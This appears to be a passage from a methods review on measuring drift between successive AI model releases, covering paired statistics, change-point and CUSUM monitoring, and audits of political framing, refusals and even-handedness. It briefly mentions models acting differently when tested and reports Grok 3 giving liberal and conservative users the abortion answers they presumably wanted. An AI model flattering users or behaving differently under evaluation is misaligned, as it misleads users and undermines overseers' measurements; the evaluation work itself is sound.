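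A correlation of 0.3 is realistic. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), a study of whether models act differently when tested in Indian languages, estimated it at 0.31 for harmless prompts and 0.45 for harmful ones. In Kaplan's experiments, answers to paraphrases of one question were similar enough to multiply the variance of a comparison by up to three. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that the correct standard error on one reading test was three times the naive one, because many of the questions were about the same passage.

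The correction by 3.7 is too harsh, though, if every release answered the same 40 prompts. The prompt about hospitals raises the share for releases A and E alike, so most of its effect disappears when the evaluator subtracts one from the other. To take advantage of this, the evaluator calculates the change from A to E separately for each prompt, then uses the average of the 40 changes and the spread among them. The variance of the average change is:

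Var = 2σ² × [ρ(1 − r)/40 + (1 − ρ)/400]

σ² is the variance of a single answer, about 0.227 here. The new quantity, r, is the correlation between the prompts' underlying tendencies in the two releases. It is 1 if the prompts that bring out the frame most in release A also do so in release E, and 0 if there is no relation. These are the z-scores for the same 12-point rise:

| Correlation r between releases | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
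|---|---|---|---|---|
| z-score, A to E | 1.85 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 3.6 |

At 0.9, pairing fully offsets the loss from repeated answers. To check for a trend across all five releases, the evaluator can calculate the slope for each prompt and test whether the average of the 40 slopes is above zero. Both methods require a record of which prompt produced each answer.

### New prompts or more repeats

For the same number of extra answers, adding prompts reduces the variance more than adding repeats, because more repeats reduce only the second term in the formula's brackets, while more prompts reduce both. With r at 0.8, going from 10 to 20 answers per prompt cuts the variance by 27%, while going from 40 to 80 prompts cuts it by 50%. Without pairing, even unlimited repeats of the same 40 prompts would raise the z-score only from 1.85 to about 2.06.

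Wang (2025) makes a good case for asking each question several times in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. He compared many pairs of models on standard tests and found that, once he paired their results, random variation between answers to the same question usually outweighed variation between questions. On a test of 164 programming problems, pairing alone reduced the smallest significant difference from 11 points to 8, and averaging repeated answers reduced it further, to between 2 and 4. Successive releases of one model are often similar, so repeats may well be worthwhile, especially when good prompts are slow to write. For the same total number of answers, though, new prompts help at least as much, and they make the result depend less on a few unusual questions.

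Metaxa and Engler's 15 to 25 repetitions suit a different purpose, finding out how a model usually responds to one prompt. Answers to different wordings of the same question are related, so an evaluator who asks 40 questions in three wordings each should calculate changes by question rather than treat the 120 wordings as separate questions.

Lowering the temperature does not replace repeats either. In Miller's example with true-or-false questions, setting the temperature to zero removes the random variation between answers to the same question but triples the variance between questions, because a model that was right 60% of the time on a question is now always right.

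### A model for the whole series

A mixed model combines the trend, the pairing and the repeats in one equation. A simple version for the invented series is:

ln[pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ)] = β₀ + β₁tⱼ + uᵢ + vᵢⱼ + wⱼ

Here pᵢⱼ is the probability that an answer by release j to prompt i contains the frame, and tⱼ runs from 0 for release A to 4 for release E. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, which keeps the predicted probabilities between 0 and 1. The other terms are:

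- β₀, the starting level
- β₁, the trend, which is what the evaluator wants to know
- uᵢ, how strongly prompt i tends to bring out the frame in every release
- vᵢⱼ, any special reaction of release j to prompt i
- wⱼ, the amount by which release j as a whole departs from the trend.

The last three vary around zero, and the software estimates by how much. In the invented series, β₁ is about 0.13, so the odds of the frame appearing rise by about 14% with each release.

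Leaving a term out of a statistical model can waste data or create false confidence. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) compared six language models on 1,497 questions in 14 subjects. The first mixed model had a term for the subject but none for the individual question, so it lost most of the benefit of pairing. Adding the question term reduced the standard error of a comparison from 1.57 points to 1.30.

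Leaving out the term wⱼ would make the drift estimate look more certain than it is, because two training runs with the same aims can produce models that differ by accident. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026), a study of how language models generalize grammatical structure across languages, could estimate this variation because it trained 72 separate models. An outside evaluator sees only one model per release and has to estimate wⱼ from how far the releases scatter around the line, and five releases give little information about that scatter.

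### Measuring the noise floor directly

These formulas depend on assumptions, so it helps to check them against answers from a system that has not changed. Ning and Li (2026), in *Same Agent, Different Answers*, did this for a model that answers questions using a search index. They asked it 400 questions, each twice with a small index and twice with a larger one. Answers from different indexes disagreed in meaning in 21.1% of cases, but two answers from the same index disagreed in 10.9%. Only the remaining 10.2 points could be due to the larger index. With one answer per index, they would have reported about twice the real effect.

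Kaplan used repeated samples to check his error bars. Each of 40 model configurations answered his questions about self-interest twice. The true difference between the two samples was zero, and the 95% intervals excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the expected 5%. But when he ran the same unmodified model on different servers, its results varied by up to about 3 points, as much as each step in the invented series. Two batches collected in one sitting can therefore underestimate the noise floor, so the evaluator should repeat the baseline questions on several days.

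Simulation can provide a reference for older models that can no longer be queried. In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) compared 12 open-weight models, three successive generations each of Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma. They tested each model on truthfulness, fairness and safety with five sets of 200 questions, each in three prompt formats. Scores moved up or down by an average of 8.00 points from one generation to the next.

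To estimate how much movement chance alone would produce, they pooled each line's correct answers over its three generations and treated the pooled rate as the true rate for each generation. They then simulated new scores at that rate 5,000 times. The simulated scores moved by an average of 2.22 points even though the true rate was fixed, because ups and downs don't cancel out when absolute changes are averaged. The real scores moved 3.6 times as much.

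Fan and colleagues call this a reference, not a significance test. Their simulation treats every score as independent, but all the models answered the same questions, which makes changes less noisy, and the three prompt formats gave related results, which makes changes noisier. They could not calculate the correct noise level because they saved only each test's totals, not the individual answers.

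An average of absolute changes also detects gradual drift poorly. In the invented series, the same kind of simulation with independent answers would give an average change of 2.7 points between neighbouring releases when nothing has changed. The observed average is 3.0, so the drift would be almost undetectable. The measure ignores the series' only remarkable feature, that every change goes in the same direction.

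In the real data, they often did not. Scores fell in 47.5% of the transitions. These are three of the lines on the researchers' version of BBQ, a test of social bias, and one of them on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions:

| Model line and test | First generation | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi, BBQ | 40.8% | 56.3% | 63.5% |
| Qwen, BBQ | 40.7% | 65.0% | 43.0% |
| Gemma, BBQ | 31.7% | 30.3% | 65.0% |
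| Gemma, TruthfulQA | 44.8% | 35.2% | 29.7% |

Yi's score rose twice, Qwen's rose and fell back, and Gemma's jumped once on BBQ while declining twice on TruthfulQA. All of these changes contribute to the average of 8 points, but only Yi's rise and Gemma's decline look like drift, and that is a guess based on three generations. Some of the models also got larger between generations.

### Five chatbot configurations over thirty days

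The most useful study for telling gradual drift from single steps is *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026), which examines how far an ordinary user can rely on a chatbot's political judgements. From September 13 to October 12, 2026, Vasilyev questioned five consumer chatbot configurations daily through their chat windows: Mistral's chatbot in its "Think" mode, Gemini Flash 3.6, Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 5 at two levels of effort.

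Each chatbot scored 40 actions by American presidents, from Obama to Trump's second term, on a scale of −5 to +5 for their effect on the country over 50 years. It also scored 15 hypothetical reforms from 1 to 5. Every score came with a confidence level and a comment of up to 100 characters. Vasilyev ran both lists twice a day in fresh chats, one run straight after the other, which gave 16,500 judgements.

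The two runs on the same day provide the noise floor. For the presidential actions, they differed by an average of 0.27 to 0.39 points for Gemini and the Claude configurations, and by 0.55 for Mistral. To measure change over time, Vasilyev took every pair of days that were d days apart and averaged the absolute difference between their scores:

drift(d) = average of |score on day t + d − score on day t|

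Scores from consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more than scores from the same day. Vasilyev attributes the extra difference to the order of the items, which he shuffled every day but kept the same for both runs within a day. News is a less likely cause, because most of the presidential actions were years old. The same-day noise floor didn't include variation from item order, so it was too low for comparing different days. Shuffling the items for every run would have been a better design.

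After that first jump, the differences grew slowly. For four of the five configurations, scores 25 days apart differed by 0.06 to 0.14 points more than scores one day apart, and the differences grew even less for the reforms. Switching chatbots usually changed the scores more than waiting did. Scores from different chatbots on the same day differed by 0.67 to 0.88 points, except for the two Opus settings, which had similar scores.

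Mistral was the exception, because its differences kept growing with time, from 0.67 points after one day to about 1.0 after 25. The daily averages show a single step rather than steady drift. Mistral's scores and confidence dropped on September 27 and stayed at the new level. That day, the chat window's "incognito" option was renamed "Temporary chat", and the next day the separate Think option disappeared. Mistral was moving accounts to a new version of its service. Afterwards, the comments were at least about three times as long, confidence was about a point lower, and the scores were milder.

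A single step can produce a smoothly rising curve because the calculation compares pairs of days, and pairs further apart are more likely to have one day on each side of the step. Here the step fell between day 14 and day 15. It separates only 1 in 29 of the pairs that are one day apart, 20% of those five days apart, 50% of those ten days apart, and all of those 16 or more days apart. The average difference therefore climbs as the gap widens, although the chatbot changed only once. An evaluator should always plot the values by date before interpreting such a curve.

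Vasilyev found two other unannounced changes:

- On six days in September, Claude Sonnet 5 said that its training data ended in August 2026, when it usually said January. On those days its comments were 16% longer, and it rated the reforms as less contested and less beneficial. Its scores for the presidential actions hardly changed.
- On five days between September 15 and 21, both Opus settings gave more neutral answers. The share of actions they scored as zero, normally 2.5% or less, rose to 8% at one setting and 14% at the other. The episode ended on September 22, the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5, and Vasilyev does not know the cause.

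Neither change lasted, so neither counts as drift or a step change. But an evaluator who had collected all of Opus 5's answers on September 16 and all of its successor's in October might have reported that the new release was more willing to take a position. Collecting each model's answers over several weeks makes this mistake less likely.

Vasilyev tested the changes by shuffling days between the "before" and "after" groups. He did not test the five unusual Opus days, because he had picked them out by looking at the data. Instead, he compared all the days before the release of Opus 5.5 with all the days after it, a split he had not chosen to fit the results, and 11 of 12 measures still differed significantly. Shuffling single days makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is, because neighbouring days tend to resemble each other. This hardly matters for Mistral, because on five of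 eight measures every daily value after the switch was beyond every daily value before it.

The study used one English prompt for each list and measured scores more than framing, so it cannot show whether the chatbots' framing drifted. But it does show that a chatbot can change with little or no sign in the chat window, as three did within one month.

### Change-point tests

When the date of a possible step is unknown, a change-point test searches for it. Milošević and Perović (2026), in *Change-point analysis of textual data*, describe a version for word counts that also works for frames. If a word's frequency never changed, the first 40% of the text should contain about 40% of its occurrences. For each possible date k, the test calculates the shortfall or excess:

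dₖ = Cₖ − (Mₖ / M) × C

Cₖ is the number of occurrences up to date k, C is the total number, Mₖ is the amount of text up to date k, and M is the total amount of text. The best candidate for a change is the date where dₖ is largest relative to its expected noise.

The noise estimate matters as much here as in a simple comparison. Milošević and Perović tried their test on 68,542 abstracts of machine learning papers from 2007 to 2025, following the words "topic", "cluster" and "learn". They used binary segmentation, which finds the strongest change, divides the series there and then searches each part again. All nine candidate changes were significant when they treated every word as an independent draw, but only four were when they estimated the noise by resampling whole abstracts, which keeps words from the same abstract together. For model answers, the evaluator should resample whole prompts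 with all their answers.

A change-point test checks for any change, so it can report gradual drift as a step. In the invented series, the test would place a step after release B or after release C, with a z-score of 3.4 if the answers are independent. Binary segmentation of a longer series could split a smooth rise into several steps. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026), which looks for turning points during a model's training, mentions a common remedy, a penalty for each additional segment. The penalty limits the number of steps, but the method still represents a gradual rise as steps.

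To decide between the two explanations, the evaluator can fit both:

| Release | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed share | 30% | 33% | 36% | 39% | 42% |
| Straight line | 30% | 33% | 36% | 39% | 42% |
| One step after B | 31.5% | 31.5% | 39% | 39% | 39% |

The line fits perfectly because the numbers are invented to lie on it. But the step is never more than 3 points off, and each share has a standard error of about 2.4 points even if all 400 answers are independent, so the data do not rule out a single step. With four times as many independent answers, the standard error would be 1.2 points and the step would fit badly. Release F could also help distinguish the two, since the line predicts 45% and the step predicts 39%.

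### Watching a chatbot as results come in

An evaluator who questions a chatbot every week does not want to wait for the end of the series. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats such monitoring as a choice of when to raise an alarm, with a trade-off between false alarms and delay. A standard method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which statisticians have used since the 1950s. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which applies it to the steps of a model's reasoning, gives the rule:

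Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Zₜ), with an alarm when Sₜ reaches a threshold h

Zₜ is positive if the new result fits the changed level better than the old one, and negative otherwise. For a percentage, a good approximation is the result minus the midpoint between the two levels. If the baseline is 30% and the evaluator wants to catch a rise to 33%, the midpoint is 31.5%. Applied to the five releases as if they were five weekly results, the sum develops like this:

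| Result | 30% | 33% | 36% | 39% | 42% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minus 31.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 7.5 | 10.5 |
| Cumulative sum | 0 | 1.5 | 6 | 13.5 | 24 |

With a threshold of 10, the alarm comes at the fourth result, although no two neighbouring results differ significantly. The sum accumulates small rises, and the reset at zero stops a long quiet period from delaying the alarm. A second sum is needed to detect a decline. The evaluator can set the threshold by simulating a series with no change and choosing a value that the sum rarely reaches. The baseline needs plenty of answers, because if its true share were 33% rather than 30%, the sum would rise slowly even if nothing had changed.

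Some monitoring tools lack this memory by design. In their hourly checks, Chauvin and colleagues compared the latest 24 results with the previous 24 and reported a change only if the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This rule is sensible for catching sudden switches with few false alarms, but it can miss gradual drift, as can comparing each release only with the last one.

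### Many frames, many tests

The invented series has seven codes (including the open one), four tasks and ten possible pairs of releases, which makes 280 comparisons. If nothing had changed, about 14 of them would still be significant at the 5% level. Mandujano Reyes simulated a much smaller case, with four equally good models and six comparisons, and found at least one false positive 19% of the time. In his real data on six models, 5 of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction for multiple comparisons and 3 did afterwards.

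Bonferroni's correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, as in the open search for words. Holm's correction is slightly less strict. It applies that same limit to the smallest p-value, then divides the 5% by one fewer for each next smallest p-value, and stops at the first that fails. The statistics library *evalci* (2026) applies its corrections to every comparison made, so users cannot correct for only the ones they want to report.

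Running a single trend test for each frame and task avoids much of the problem, because one test replaces ten pairwise comparisons. That leaves 28 tests, for which Bonferroni's correction requires a z-score of about 3.1. If r is 0.8 between all the releases, the trend in the public-cost frame passes with pairing, at about 3.5, but fails without it, at 2.05. The evaluator can also name one frame and one task in advance as the main test and treat the others as exploratory. An alarm system that runs every week needs a method designed for repeated checks, such as CUSUM or the test that Li used to monitor judge models.

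### Claiming that nothing changed

A nonsignificant result does not show that a model stayed the same. In the comparison of releases A and B, the 90% interval for the change runs from −2.4 to 8.4 points, even with independent answers. The interval includes zero, so the change is not significant, but the frame may still have become 8 points more common.

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that nothing meaningful changed. The evaluator decides in advance how large a change would be too small to matter, for example 5 points in either direction, and may claim "no meaningful change" only if the whole 90% interval for the change lies inside those limits. The interval is 90% because the method uses two tests at the 5% level, one against a rise of 5 points and one against a fall of 5 points. Releases A and B fail this test, so the evaluator should conclude that the data are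 insufficient.

Kaplan reports his null results as bounds on the size of the difference. With reasoning on, a model whose training data was three-quarters harmful advice stayed within 3 points of one trained on correct advice, but the gap was 30 points with reasoning off. For some comparisons with another model, he says he could not rule out a change of 5 points. He also reports the smallest change his comparisons had an 80% chance of detecting, which is 2.8 standard errors. Halving the smallest detectable change requires four times as many questions.

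An evaluator needs roughly 4,000 independent answers per release to have an 80% chance of showing that a share of about 30% has changed by less than 3 points, assuming it has not changed at all. Even with that much data, the evaluator can miss drift by comparing each release only with the previous one. Each 3-point step in the invented series would have a 90% interval of about 1 to 5 points, so each would probably pass as equivalent within 5 points, even though the model would end up 12 points from where it began. Equivalence tests therefore need the same fixed baseline as tests for change.

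### How little four or five releases can show

Collecting more answers makes the share for each release more precise but does not increase the number of releases. If the true levels of five releases were in random order, the chance of an unbroken rise or fall would be 1 in 60. With four releases the chance would be 1 in 12, so even an unbroken rise or fall would not be significant at the 5% level.

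Assuming random order also understates how often chance produces a steady trend. Companies usually build a new release on the data and methods of the last one, so an accidental change can carry over. If each release started where the previous one ended and then moved up or down at random, all four steps from A to E would go the same way 1 time in 8. This could happen without anyone at the company intending a direction, and release F would be as likely to go down as up.

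A regression that treats each release as one observation accounts for how little information a few releases provide. With hundreds of independent observations, an estimated trend must be 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant. With five releases it must be 3.18, and with four, 4.30. Tests on individual answers, like the Cochran–Armitage test, do not raise the threshold when there are few releases. They show that these particular releases differ, which is a narrower claim than saying the company's models are moving in some direction.

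The narrower claim is often enough. With paired prompts, the evaluator could say with confidence that release E presents immigration as a public cost more often than release A on questions like these, and could add that releases B, C and D lie in between. To say more about the direction, the evaluator needs more points in time, such as intermediate snapshots or answers collected regularly from the chatbot. A second model line from the same company may also help, but its releases may share data with the first line, so they would not be fully independent evidence.

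## What audits of successive versions have found

The first audits of successive versions measured ability rather than politics. In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou published "How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?" Metaxa and Engler mention an analysis of this kind that found ChatGPT had become substantially worse at some tasks, such as writing code and solving mathematical problems. They say such findings encouraged companies to announce changes to their models. Later audits compared political answers across versions, recording which side a model takes, what it refuses to say and how evenly it treats opponents.

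### Political position

Several audits have given OpenAI's models the Political Compass questionnaire. In *Is GPT-4 Less Politically Biased than GPT-3.5?*, Weber, Rutinowski and colleagues (2024) ran it 100 times on a dated snapshot of each of the two models. On the economic scale, where lower numbers are further left, GPT-3.5 averaged −6.59 and GPT-4 averaged −5.40. On the social scale, where lower numbers are more libertarian, GPT-3.5 averaged −6.07 and GPT-4 averaged −4.73. With so many repeats, the differences were statistically significant, but Weber and colleagues considered them negligible.

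Part of this small move towards the centre may come from GPT-4 answering less strongly than GPT-3.5. The questionnaire has four options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral one. Weber and colleagues tested the models in their default setting and in four assigned political roles. Across all five, each model agreed with about 37% of the statements, but GPT-3.5 chose a "strongly" option 31% of the time and GPT-4 only 3%.

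Milder answers can bring a score closer to the centre even if the model never changes sides. Suppose a model takes the left-wing side on seven statements and the right-wing side on three. A strong answer counts for two points and a mild one for one, with left-wing answers counted as negative. The model's average is (−14 + 6)/10, or −0.8, if all its answers are strong, and −0.4 if all are mild. The real questionnaire weights each statement differently, but its scoring also depends on the strength of the answer.

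Weber and colleagues also gave the models a personality test, which can serve as a control topic. GPT-3.5 picked the strongest options for 29% of the items on that test, and GPT-4 never did. GPT-4 therefore seems to have had a milder style in general. A political change is still possible, because the two models could have agreed with different statements.

*Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time* (Aksoy, Weber and colleagues, 2026), by the same four researchers and a new colleague, extends that series to compare GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. The researchers identified each version by its dated name, used several prompts to ask for opinions on position statements, and tested the differences statistically. From 4,000 answers, they concluded that the newer models appear less left-leaning but still have political biases and imitate progressive personalities.

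For a study called "Turning right?", a team at Peking University repeatedly gave the Political Compass questionnaire to several ChatGPT models. The team found "a significant rightward tilt" over time in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although both models remained in the questionnaire's libertarian left quarter (Desmarais, 2025, *ChatGPT may be shifting ‘rightward’ in political bias, study finds*).

The same questionnaire can also give the opposite result. As an earlier section described, Levy Yeyati and colleagues found GPT-5.2 further left on the economic scale than GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o. Their results on the social scale were more regular, with each generation more libertarian than the last in both languages:

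| Model | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −4.15 | −4.24 |
| GPT-4o | −4.57 | −4.90 |
| GPT-5.2 | −5.20 | −5.77 |

The studies differ in their starting points as well as in the direction of change. For GPT-3.5 in English, Weber and colleagues report an economic score of −6.59, while Levy Yeyati and colleagues report −2.77. This 3.8-point gap is more than twice the largest change between generations in either study.

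The most likely reason is that Levy Yeyati and colleagues averaged the scores over six roles, including supporters of the Argentine right, while Weber and colleagues reported the default setting separately. Averaging over roles can also produce a false change between versions. GPT-4 matched the politics of all four roles Weber and colleagues assigned, but GPT-3.5 did not. If newer models play their roles more convincingly, the average will move even if their answers without a role stay the same.

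The studies also used different numbers of repeats, 100 for each role in one and three in the other, and Levy Yeyati and colleagues used undated model names. These differences could explain the whole conflict. An evaluator could check this by giving both versions of the test to the same dated snapshots and reporting each role separately.

*Changing Tunes* takes its 200 questions on 12 political topics from real changes in regulation rather than from a questionnaire. The researchers asked models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI these questions every week for 36 weeks. The models generally stayed neutral, but their answers moved slightly to the right, by amounts that varied by topic and model. The shifts often coincided with new releases. The models also became less certain and hedged more.

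The rightward shift and the extra hedging may be partly the same change. If an answer starts slightly left of centre and the next release adds qualifications to it, its left–right score will move right, towards the centre. An evaluator would have to check whether right-leaning answers moved left at the same time to separate the two. Regulations can also change during 36 weeks, so an answer about a tariff may differ because the tariff changed.

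All of these audits reduce each answer to a position, so they would miss the change from release A to release E. Of their results, only the extra hedging reported in *Changing Tunes* concerns how the models wrote.

### Refusals

A model can also influence what people read by declining to discuss a subject. AI Watchman, the monitoring project run by Metaxa and others, tracks such refusals. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) describe its results from the summer of 2025 in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*. They selected 421 topics, mostly from the research topics of the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, with another 20 from research on censorship of the Chinese web. They collected 3,121 Wikipedia articles on these topics and kept a fixed version of each so that later edits could not affect the results.

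Every two weeks, the system asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to repeat each article, and counted their refusals. GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the articles and GPT-5 refused 1.2%. DeepSeek's model refused 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese, but about 31% of articles on topics censored in China. GPT-5's lower rate fits OpenAI's statement that the model refuses less often.

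The difference in refusal rates between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 may come almost entirely from article length rather than from a relaxation of OpenAI's rules on political subjects. GPT-4.1 gave the length of the article as a reason in 69.8% of its refusals, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5. If these shares apply to the overall rates, GPT-4.1 refused about 1.2% of the articles for other reasons and GPT-5 about 1.1%.

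The stated reason for a refusal is not always believable, though. GPT-4.1 declined to repeat an article on the persecution of Uyghurs in China, which it described as very long and sensitive, but it repeated a longer article in more than 380 cases.

Three features of the method also affect comparisons over time:

- From August 15, when a model refused an article because of its length, the researchers shortened the article and tried again. This would lower the refusal rate after that date even if the model stayed the same.
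- They recognized most refusals by looking for phrases they had found in each model's first round of answers. A model that began to refuse in different words would seem to refuse less.
- They did not count answers in which a model appeared to comply but left out or replaced part of the text. They found that newer models such as GPT-5 did this increasingly often.

The project also found two sudden changes that OpenAI had not announced. Between August 18 and September 1, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for the topic "Israel Global Image" rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5's did not rise. The project kept at most ten articles per topic, so this increase represents at most four articles.

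In the week of September 2, GPT-5 refused 20% of the articles on abortion, after refusing none before. The increase came from two articles, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". Shortly afterwards, GPT-4.1's rate for abortion rose to 30%. Dai and colleagues then gave GPT-4.1 four of the prompts 100 times each:

| Article | Result in the regular check | Explicit refusals in 100 repeats |
|---|---|---|
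| History of abortion | Refused | 100 |
| Abortion | Refused | 88 |
| Anti-abortion movements | Repeated | 75 |
| Skilled worker | Repeated | 0 |

The third row shows the risk of asking only once. The regular check had counted "Anti-abortion movements" as an article that GPT-4.1 would repeat, but the model refused it three times out of four. The repeats also show that the refusals of the first two articles were not due to chance. But there were no such repeats from before the increase, so they can't show how much changed. Dai and colleagues reasonably conclude that refusals on abortion probably increased.

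Metaxa and Engler report that GPT-5's rate returned to its usual level a week later, so the change was temporary rather than gradual drift or a step change. It still mattered to people who asked about abortion that week.

The reasons the models gave for refusing are more informative about framing than the number of refusals, because two releases could refuse equally often and still lead readers to see a subject differently. GPT-4.1's reasons were mostly practical. GPT-5's were more often that an article broke content rules, made unverified claims about real people or might be defamatory. It declined the two articles on abortion, citing "potentially dangerous procedural details" and "detailed medical instructions or dosages", which frames abortion as a matter of safety.

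### Even treatment of opposing sides

Phan and colleagues tested the longest series, 23 releases from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. They used 50 pairs of political opposites, such as socialism and capitalism, or Obama and Reagan. For each pair, they asked each model to describe both subjects as good and both as bad, using five forms of request such as "Argue that" and "Tell me how".

A judge model, GPT-5.5, compared the two answers in each pair and decided whether they showed no bias, slight bias or frequent bias. The average of these verdicts is the sentiment consistency score, where a higher percentage means more even rhetoric. A second score, helpfulness consistency, measures how fully each answer does what the prompt asked. These are some of the results:

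| Release | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.4% | 52.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.6% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5 | 42.6% | 86.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 31.9% | 72.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 35.4% | 50.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 48.6% | 24.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 29.8% | 59.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| Grok 3 | 30.4% | 78.5% |
| Grok 4 | 26.8% | 74.2% |
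| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Grok 4.2 | 37.4% | 82.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |

No company's models improved steadily. GPT-5 had the highest sentiment score among OpenAI's releases, and its successor scored 11 points lower. Someone who compared only Grok 3 with Grok 4.3 would see a 5-point fall and miss the rise to 47.4% in between.

Claude 3 Opus, one of the oldest models in the series, treated opposing sides most evenly and was the least helpful. Phan and colleagues explain that a model that responds to every political request with the same caution will treat both sides alike, but it won't do what either asks. The fall in sentiment consistency from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4.1 may therefore mean that the newer model wrote more of the requested arguments, which gave the judge more rhetoric to compare.

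Some of the changes in score between versions may come from the test itself. Grok 4.1 Fast had a sentiment score of 71% on prompts such as "Argue that socialism is good" but 18% on prompts such as "Tell me how good socialism is". Adding "Don't hold back!" to the second kind raised the score to 40%. A different mix of prompts could make its lead over the other versions of Grok much larger or smaller. The choice of judge also affects the scores. GPT-5.5's answers scored 38.0% with GPT-5.5 as the judge and 26.8% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, a difference as large as the drop from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1.

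Phan and colleagues' ranking of the models depends partly on the judge, although they say it stays the same. A model they trained to be consistent comes first with every judge, but some lower positions change. GPT-5.5 is 13 points ahead of Grok 4.3 when GPT-5.5 is the judge and 3 points behind when Gemini is the judge.

Sentiment consistency comes closer to framing than the other measures in these audits, because the judge looks for techniques such as selective emphasis and unequal assignment of blame. But the score gives the amount of unevenness, not its direction, so a release that favoured the left in a fifth of the pairs could have the same score as one that favoured the right in a fifth. The score would also stay the same if a new release changed its framing of both sides in the same way, for example by discussing both gun control and gun rights in terms of cost rather than public safety.

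### A change that the average hid

In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) asked models for their own position, whereas Phan and colleagues tell the model which side to argue. The audit compared Grok 3 in February 2026 with Grok 4.3 in July. In each conversation, a scripted user first revealed a political identity through small talk, then asked about abortion and pressed twice for a direct answer. Timoneda used five identities, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative, and ran 50 conversations for each.

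A judge model placed every position on a scale from 0, meaning that abortion should be illegal in all cases, to 10, meaning that it should be legal in all cases. These are the average positions when Grok took one:

| User | Grok 3 | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly liberal | 9.2 | 3.9 to 4.7, depending on the turn |
| Moderately conservative | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| Strongly conservative | 0 (only two answers) | 0.8 |
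| All users, with refusals counted as 5 | 5.10 | 4.72 |

Grok 3 seldom took a position until the user had pressed it twice, and then it gave both liberals and conservatives the answers they presumably wanted. Grok 4.3 took positions sooner, and it took them with conservatives more often than Grok 3 did. It still leaned towards conservative users but no longer towards liberal ones.

The overall average barely moved, from 5.10 to 4.72, because most answers were refusals and each of them counted as a 5. A group's average with refusals included is:

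group average = 5 + share of answers with a position × (average position − 5)

Grok 3 gave strongly conservative users 150 answers and took a position in only two, both at 0, the far end of the scale. The other 148 count as 5, the centre, so the group average is 5 + (2/150) × (0 − 5), or 4.93. Scores for liberal and conservative users can also cancel each other out. An audit that reported only the average would have classified both releases as centrist.

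Timoneda counts an answer as a refusal if it gives both sides without taking one. By that rule, both invented answers about legalization would be refusals with a score of 5, so the scores would not show the shift from separated families to public cost. But Timoneda argues that an answer without a position can still convey a view, for example in how a model words its refusal. A natural next step would be to compare how the two Grok releases worded their refusals.

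The evidence for the change in Grok is good but hard to check. Timoneda collected the February conversations before preregistering the main study, and one judge model scored both releases. Nobody can repeat the Grok 3 half of the comparison, because that model is no longer available.

Between the same two releases, Phan and colleagues' score for sentiment consistency fell from 30.4% to 25.2%, and their score for helpfulness consistency fell from 78.5% to 71.5%. The drop in sentiment consistency fits Timoneda's finding that Grok became less even-handed. The drop in helpfulness consistency seems to contradict the finding that Grok 4.3 was more likely to take a position, but both results may be correct, because a model can become less likely to write arguments on request and more likely to state an opinion.

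### Developers' own tests

OpenAI and Anthropic also measure political bias in their models. According to Timoneda, OpenAI's October 2025 evaluation grades answers to about 500 prompts written with different political slants. Anthropic's November 2025 evaluation uses paired prompts to have a model argue opposing positions, and compares Anthropic's models with competitors' models on even-handedness and refusals.

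Both tests vary the slant of the prompt but not the identity of the user, and both stop after one answer. They would probably have missed much of the change in Grok, which depended on who was asking and appeared when users pressed the model.

According to Metaxa and Engler, OpenAI mainly seeks objectivity, while Anthropic seeks even-handedness. If a new release gives one side of a dispute less room because that side has weaker evidence, it might do better than the old release on a test of objectivity but worse on a test of even-handedness.

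A developer's scores can be compared across releases only if the test prompts, the judge and the system prompt stay the same. When Phan and colleagues added Anthropic's public system prompt on even-handedness to Claude models, sentiment consistency rose and helpfulness consistency fell by about as much. If a company tested one release with such instructions and the next without them, the difference would look like a change in the model. Anthropic has published its paired prompts, so outsiders can avoid this problem by running the same test on every release still available.

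### Where the audits agree and why they conflict

The most consistent finding across the audits is that newer models express themselves more cautiously. GPT-4 chose fewer strong answers than GPT-3.5, and the models in *Changing Tunes* hedged more over time. Jiang and colleagues compared five OpenAI models using general prompts and found that each generation acknowledged trade-offs more often than the last. These findings come from three different instruments, so a shared error is less likely.

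There is also some agreement that lasting changes tend to come in steps. The shifts reported in *Changing Tunes* often coincided with releases. Vasilyev found only one lasting change among five chatbots, which came when Mistral changed its system.

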